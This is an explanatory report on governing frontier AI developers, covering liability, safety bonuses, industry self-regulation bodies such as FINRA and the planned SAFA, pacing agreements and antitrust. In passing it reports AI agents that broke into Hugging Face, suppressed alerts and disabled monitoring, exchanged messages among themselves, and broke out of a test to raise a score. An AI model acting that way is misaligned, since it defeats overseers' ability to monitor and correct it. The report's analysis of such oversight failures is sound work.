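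In the two-firm race, a reward for care works as well as a penalty for rushing, provided it is worth more than 22 to a firm with a careful rival. Protection from lawsuits is worth that much only if the firm expects to lose that much in lawsuits without it. A firm that expects to win in court, or to go bankrupt before it pays, has little reason to seek certification. How well Ball's reward works therefore depends on how strong the liability law is.

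The protection would also stop victims from recovering money from a certified developer if someone used its model to harm them. In return, they would get precautions taken before the harm, which are worth more if the certifiers are strict. Several certifiers would compete, so a developer might look for the most lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but critics have the same worry about companies that choose their own evaluators. Because the protection covers only misuse by customers, it would not have applied when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

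### California asks for the profits

California's lawsuit over that break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, shows what a state can attempt under existing law. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to impose penalties, order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones.

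Taking the profits avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company that has gained from rushing has the money to give back. The amount taken also doesn't depend on how much harm occurred, which matters when a break-in does limited damage but could have done much more. In the two-firm race, rushing against a careful rival raises a firm's expected winnings by 30, from 50 to 80. If a court took back that 30 every time, the firm would stay careful without any increase in *D*. But courts do not catch every case, and the firm would still rush unless the chance of losing the 30 was above about 73%. The court would also have to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from taking risks, which is much harder than in this example, where the table gives the figure.

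Even if California wins, OpenAI's shareholders will bear most of the cost. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and named Sam Altman as a defendant too. Its attorney general accuses both of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. Suing a chief executive can make the person who decides bear some of the loss, and a company can do the same through executive pay.

### What an executive gains from a launch

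AI companies pay their senior staff largely in shares. Suppose an executive holds shares worth $50 million. Rushing a launch would raise their value to $55 million, but it would also raise the chance of an accident that makes them worthless from 2% to 10%. An executive who can sell soon after the launch, before any accident, gains $5 million by rushing. One who must keep the shares until the danger has passed can expect them to be worth, on average, $49.5 million if the company rushes and $49 million if it takes care, so there is little temptation to rush. A $2 million launch bonus would make rushing tempting again.

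In January 2020, while the 737 MAX was grounded, Boeing offered its new chief executive, David Calhoun, a $7 million award that depended on milestones including the aircraft's safe return to service. This gave him a financial stake in a decision that belonged to regulators. Boeing later withheld the award because the 777X, another aircraft covered by the milestones, was late.

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing changed its annual bonuses. Financial results had previously determined 75% of the bonus. Under the new plan, safety and quality counted for 60% in the division that makes airliners. It is hard to tell whether this made the aircraft safer, because the FAA also limited MAX production and increased its inspections that year.

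There is little evidence from nuclear power on whether tying bonuses to safety works. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs California's Diablo Canyon reactors, has included an index of the reactors' safety and reliability in its bonus plan. By 2018 about half of the bonus score depended on various kinds of safety. That November a worn hook on one of the company's old transmission towers broke, and the power line started a wildfire that killed 85 people. The bonuses may have made the reactors safer, but they did not get the company to replace the hook.

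### Bonuses for silence

The drilling company Transocean shows how a safety bonus can fail to reflect serious danger. Eleven people died on its rig *Deepwater Horizon* in April 2010. A year later, Transocean awarded its executives safety bonuses for 2010, which it called the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". The bonus formula relied on the overall rate and severity of incidents, which had been low on the company's other rigs. After an outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

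A bonus for having few incidents can also reward people for hiding them, much as the threat of suspension kept pilots from reporting incidents before NASA's reporting system existed. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that there was little research on whether such bonuses suppress reports of workplace injuries, though several experts thought some kinds did.

The danger would be greater at an AI company, where staff often have to search for an incident before anyone knows it happened. A bonus for having few known escapes by AI agents would reward a team for reading fewer of the agents' records. It would be safer to base bonuses on measures that a team can't improve by checking less, such as how quickly it fixes reported problems or how few serious problems outside evaluators find that it had missed. Staff who conceal an incident should lose their whole bonus, and reporting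 one should not reduce it.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer ties its executives' bonuses to the safety of its models. In 2024, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in computer security, after Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' email through its systems. Listed American companies must recover bonuses they paid executives on the basis of misstated accounts, but no such rule covers bonuses paid on the basis of misstated risks.

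A developer could go further by holding back part of its executives' pay in cash for several years and cancelling it if there is a serious accident. Cash doesn't rise in value after a successful launch, so executives would lose more from an accident without gaining more from a success. If the executive who must keep the shares also had $10 million of such pay, being careful would be worth $58.8 million to them and rushing would be worth $58.5 million.

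## Can rival companies write and enforce common safety rules?

A company that ties its executives' pay to safety still has to compete with companies that don't. Rivals can remove that disadvantage by agreeing to follow the same rules. The chemical industry tried this in the 1980s, and its public pollution records let researchers check whether it worked.

### A pledge without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Every member of the association had to pledge to follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Companies assessed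 their own progress, and through the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government each year, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let poor performers join to disguise their records and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

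The comparison could understate the programme's benefits if non-members copied its methods, because both groups would then have improved. But a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013), produced an even less favourable result. Covering 1988 to 2001 and correcting for the kinds of company that chose to join, the study estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

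The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because accidents are rare and both estimates depend on how well the correction worked. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion immediately damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, the programme helped companies do what was already in their financial interest, but did little to reduce the harm to others.

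### Why brokers obey FINRA

American stockbrokers have a much stronger industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it writes rules for its members and can discipline them. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, whose fees fund it. It inspects them and can fine a firm, suspend a broker or expel either from the business. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep trading for the public.

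The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against FINRA's punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably can't put a company out of business on its own authority.

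The two-firm race shows why both compulsory membership and penalties matter. A firm with a careful rival gains 22 by rushing. Suppose both firms join a body that forbids rushing, catches a firm that rushes with probability *p*, and fines it *F*. If a firm can leave the body at a cost of *L*, it will never pay a fine larger than *L*, because it would rather leave. The rule therefore works only if

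*p* × (the smaller of *F* and *L*) > 22.

If the body catches half of all violations, both the fine and the cost of leaving must be above 44. Responsible Care had no fine. A broker that leaves loses its whole business.

Even a body that meets this condition solves only one of the two problems in the race. It stops the companies from undercutting each other, but they will still choose the rules that suit them as a group and can ignore the harm to everyone else. An outside agency has to insist on the further rules needed to protect everyone else, which is a second reason for having one above the industry body.

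FINRA also shows the limits of this arrangement. A committee of its own board reported in 2009 that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. The SEC also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings about him for years.

### From a forum to an authority

AI companies began with something closer to Responsible Care. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance and helps its members share information about threats, but it can't inspect or punish them.

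In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA that would test the most powerful models before release. He wanted the United States to lead it and expected industry to provide most of the money, because top engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

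Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted government involvement. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 reports in the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

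Their plan, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported from unnamed sources, is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would operate without government oversight. As 李 describes it, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
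- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards
- certifying auditors

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests of their own, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

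It was equally unclear who would join. The first round was not expected to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the thresholds that decide which models need an evaluation. The three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and apparently had not done so by the beginning of December.

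| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Only with difficulty, because of its insurer | Not if it trades for the public | Apparently yes |
| Who checks? | The company | Mostly staff from other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps SAFA too |
| What is the worst penalty? | Expulsion, never used | Suspension, which could threaten its insurance | Expulsion from the business | Not announced |
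| Which agency stands behind it? | None | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The SEC | None |

SAFA would improve on Responsible Care by having outsiders do the checking. In the formula, this would raise *p*, but *F* and *L* remain unknown. Leaving might become costly if large customers or insurers required certification, as the nuclear insurer requires INPO membership, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

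### What six companies promised the president

Five days after the news of SAFA, a larger group made a looser agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

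1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outsider also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

This is close to the three lines of defence plus an outside assessor, and would be an improvement at any company that lacked one of the layers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty, and lets each company choose its own assessor. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump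 on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord's best feature is its membership, which includes Meta and xAI, neither of them a founder of SAFA, and Nvidia, whose chief executive had opposed new rules. But the accord is easier to sign because it requires so little of its members, and King and Lenox found that easy terms attract companies with something to hide as well as careful ones. Neither the accord nor the reported plans for SAFA include a limit on how fast members may develop more capable models.

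### Agreeing on a speed

Amodei proposed such limits two weeks before he signed the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

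He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make a model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps. First, each company would host embedded evaluators, because companies cannot rely on a rival's limits unless someone can check them. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

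By November Amodei wanted a law, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he proposes one that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. He suggests, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

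The same month, OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal, under which companies would adopt a series of limits on their models' capabilities and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards met a matching standard. This requires a measure of capability that means the same thing at every company, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

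Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4. A lower score is better. To compare scores fairly, all the companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and allow for differences in how their models divide up words.

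Pachocki published OpenAI's scores to start the process. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the models discussed earlier, such openness can either support or undermine restraint.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. First, the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies teach models to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Second, companies could easily game it. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement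 learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the first problem. Among open models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, two years of progress would take a little under four years under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so neatly, and the cap could slow progress less than this, since companies would put their effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

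That is still a substantial delay. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Perplexity would probably work best as one of several limits, and Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, already allows for other measurements.

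### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two companies that share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour face little legal risk under this rule. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

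A pacing agreement between companies may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low-priced engineering would be dangerous, but the court held, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. The companies' best argument is that pacing would give customers safer products as well as fewer of them. No court has decided whether that is enough.

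If SAFA's members refused to deal with a company that broke the rules, they might face a charge of illegal boycott. A guild of dress designers lost such a case in 1941. It had boycotted shops that sold copied designs, held its own trials and fined its members. A private body therefore needs the government's permission more as its penalties get stronger.

Several writers want the government to say more clearly what it allows. An article in Lawfare argues that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance promising to judge genuine safety research under the rule of reason. ProMarket points to an existing procedure through which companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. These measures would help with shared research and incident reports, but a favourable reply does not stop private parties from suing for three times their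 losses.

An agreed pause is harder to protect from antitrust challenges. In a comment to the two agencies, the Mercatus Center, which is generally friendly to cooperation between companies, says the main question is whether the cooperation would harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A pause deliberately restricts output and innovation. It presents the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form", according to a second article in Lawfare. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids the problem, because each company would adopt the limits individually. But companies that discuss their limits and then announce identical ones may struggle to persuade a court that they had no agreement.

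The government has sent contradictory signals about cooperation between AI companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, writes that the accord looks like "a soft antitrust waiver", because it gives federal approval to regular meetings between competitors. Yet Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and the morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. On Austin's reading, the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest. A company with good legal advice would probably attend the meetings but avoid discussing whether to slow down.

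Some critics think the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Some suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would also protect agreements unrelated to safety. In the 1960s, American carmakers agreed to share their work on controlling exhaust fumes. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the introduction of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only agreed safety measures, required a government official at the meetings and had an expiry date.

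### Who gets to write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few large companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable. If a required set of tests costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

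Companies have misused safety standards this way before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against a rule that would have allowed plastic conduit in buildings. They won by four votes. A plastics manufacturer sued one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it in 1988.

According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks similarly accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to brand-name drug makers designing the approval process for their generic competitors. Open models are especially vulnerable to such rules because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own computers. A rule that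 requires monitoring could therefore ban open models without mentioning them.

The record so far is mixed. The main duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they spare the start-ups that critics said the law would crush. SAFA's rules would also apply first to its founders' own models. But the founders would set the thresholds that later determine who else has to comply, and 李 reports that people in the industry fear open-model developers will have little say. SAFA would answer much of this criticism if it gave smaller developers seats, published its reasons for each threshold and let developers appeal to someone outside the organization.

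Others object that the rules would be too weak. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution), wants a way to ensure that AI companies decide in the public interest. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that banks listen to the government supervisors who work inside them, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, because the banks can face serious penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix the problems it finds and a clear division of responsibility.

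The history of other industries mostly supports these critics. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO until the government closed the plant, and Austin notes that FINRA has the SEC behind it, while SAFA would have no one behind it. But a government agency's backing helps only if the agency wants the rules enforced. Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Under a president who has called warnings about AI "hoaxes", an official overseer could just as easily stop SAFA from adopting a strict standard.

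Gadinis prefers the accountants' solution. In 1973 the profession's own bodies formed a committee, which he describes as a club, to write international accounting standards. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but over nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

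This is a better model for SAFA than a club its members control, and it would protect the standards from both companies and presidents. It still depends on governments, because the club reformed to get something it wanted from the SEC, and companies follow the standards because the law requires it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had suggested a similar division of labour in June. Private organisations would test models, and the government would authorise and inspect the testers and could block a dangerous release. A state or foreign government could also apply pressure, for example by accepting SAFA's certificates only if SAFA's board were independent.

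### Companies and countries that stay outside

Even a well-enforced rule binds only the companies it covers. If SAFA's members agree to slow down, the delay they can achieve before outsiders catch up equals their initial lead, however much they slow. Suppose they are six months ahead of every outsider and agree to develop AI at half their usual speed. The outsiders gain half a month on them every month and catch up after a year. The members make six months' worth of progress in that year, so the delay is six months. If they slow to a quarter of their usual speed instead, the outsiders catch up in eight months, and the delay is again six months.

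Amodei hopes slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. If Chinese developers are only months behind, American companies can't gain that much time on their own. They would need either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This calculation is too pessimistic if outsiders advance partly by imitating the leaders, because they would slow down too. It also leaves out what the members can do with six months, such as fixing the safeguards that failed in July.

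Efforts towards a wider agreement made some progress in the autumn of 2026. According to Stan, the EU and 21 national governments jointly called for international supervision of frontier AI in late September. Elon Musk suggested that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models before release. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

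The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down closer cooperation. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. A hotline and a statement of intent don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but they could give each government early warning of trouble on the other side.

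## Which differences between AI and reactors or aircraft matter for these designs?

The inspections, vetoes and common rules that AI companies might borrow rest on the assumption that an organisation with the right arrangements can run a dangerous technology safely. Sociologists have disputed this since the 1980s, and AI differs from reactors and aircraft in ways that could make the assumption less likely to hold.

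### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that some systems will eventually have a serious accident despite the warnings and safeguards that engineers usually add. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can respond.

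A new safeguard can make such a system worse, because it is another part that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems with both properties if an accident could be catastrophic.

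Other researchers replied by studying organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, including two US Navy aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, trained constantly and duplicated important jobs. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. According to a passage from the political scientist Scott Sagan quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the researchers assumed that well-designed organisations can make up for people's weaknesses, but not that people are rational.

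Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and there had never been one. But that record can't settle the argument. If, for example, the chance of an accidental explosion were 1% a year under Perrow's theory and 0.01% under his critics', the chance of having none in the 48 years from 1945 to 1993 would be about 62% and 99.5% respectively. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would then be only 62% confident that the critics were right.

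Sagan therefore looked at near misses, where the two theories make different predictions. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces Sagan's comparison, which includes these:

| | If good organisation prevents accidents | If Perrow is right |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They make the system safer | They add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Safety | It is the organisation's first priority | It competes with other goals |
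| Training | Exercises prepare people for emergencies | Nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents and simulations | Denial and false reports get in the way |

Formerly secret records mostly fitted Perrow's predictions. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to warn of Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a bomber over the station as a backup, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If one of the bombs had exploded, it could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm. The United States ended these armed patrols the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. That counts as learning, though a bomber on a similar patrol had lost four bombs over Spain two years earlier.

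Dulac and colleagues think the good safety records of air traffic control and aircraft carriers don't refute Perrow, since neither system is tightly coupled (controllers keep aircraft far apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its landings). But they also think Perrow was wrong to treat backups as almost the only way to make a system safer, because engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or add slack.

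AI companies can act on this advice. The 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident became an interactively complex system when they found a way to exchange messages. Closing that channel would have removed a hazard, while adding a monitor would have introduced another part that could fail. If the monitor used the same model as the agents, both might fail for the same reason. A similar failure happened in the 1980s, when an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each engine.

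### How similar do the industries have to be?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics of such lessons point out that software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about AI's risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply useful concepts, show which past failures to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In one of the reviewed works, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concludes that an AI company can't put off safety research until the company is about to succeed, because its ideas would leak and its rivals would be close behind.

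Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not exceptional. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and a model with a high score can still be part of an unsafe system.) They find six failings behind past disasters that they also see in the AI industry: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, permanent rush, a dislike of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and a habit of blaming operators or users. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and the risk department responded by changing an assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates caused losses on bonds, which set off the run that brought down the bank.

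Nobody needed a new science to prevent that, and the same is true of many failures at AI companies. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about the dangers of hypothetical future AI, and their evidence doesn't justify this. It shows that organisations keep failing in familiar ways, but more capable models might also fail in new ones. Hatz's defence is also limited, because copying an institution requires more similarity between industries than learning from a failure does. A copied institution will work for AI only if AI meets the conditions that made it work elsewhere.

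### A technology that changes every few months

An inspector who learned to assess an airliner in 1980 could still use most of that knowledge in 1996, but an AI inspector's knowledge goes out of date much sooner. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between INPO's visits to a nuclear plant.

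The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

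Software tasks that a computer can check are also easier for AI than much real work. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes there 80% of the time are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's measure suggest. If the gap stayed at 33 times and task lengths kept doubling, real work would lag by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so progress on real work may also be slower.

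In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI). Even at the low end of that range, a fixed two-year inspection cycle would be too slow.

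A rule could require a new inspection whenever a model's measured ability doubles, rather than on fixed dates. Kroll and colleagues also point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running while engineers constantly change them. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, the team delays new features. Leaders can overrule the delay, but a formal review must follow.

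This is a rare example of technology companies agreeing to delay launches and often doing so. It works partly because downtime soon costs them money. Where safety has no such financial benefit, Kroll and colleagues say the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

### Learning without a disaster

Aviation became safer partly by investigating crashes, but the worst AI accident might leave no one able to learn from it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers therefore can't test AI to the point of catastrophic failure, and have no long accident record from which to calculate the risk.

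Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone can't prove this, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts. AI developers have no such rates for the ways a model might go wrong.

Near misses can partly replace accidents as a source of lessons, and AI has had many, including at least 80 that California says OpenAI admitted to. But nobody knows how closely they resemble the accident that matters most. An agent that breaks out of a test to raise its score may reveal little about what a far more capable agent would do.

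Lessons can also easily stay hidden, as happened with nuclear weapons. Borrie reports that American weapons were involved in thousands of incidents, but that the public learned the full extent only when the government released records years later.

### Machines that nobody can fully explain

Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to predict how a core will respond to most changes, but AI developers can't fully explain how a model produces its answers. This weakens the comparison between AI companies and high-reliability organisations. Two of the researchers who studied those organisations, quoted by Dulac and colleagues, said that staff there "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

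Some organisations run machines they don't fully understand. After two decades, NASA still could not fully explain why foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time. AI development resembles the shuttle more than the aircraft carrier, which is worrying because NASA lost two of its five shuttles.

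A company can limit the damage from a failure without predicting its cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that ships carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed every way a ship could sink. For AI, the equivalents would be a sealed test environment, a limit on what each agent can access and a reliable way to shut the agent down. These safeguards don't require a complete theory of the model, but they must withstand a system that may try to get around them.

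### Danger before release

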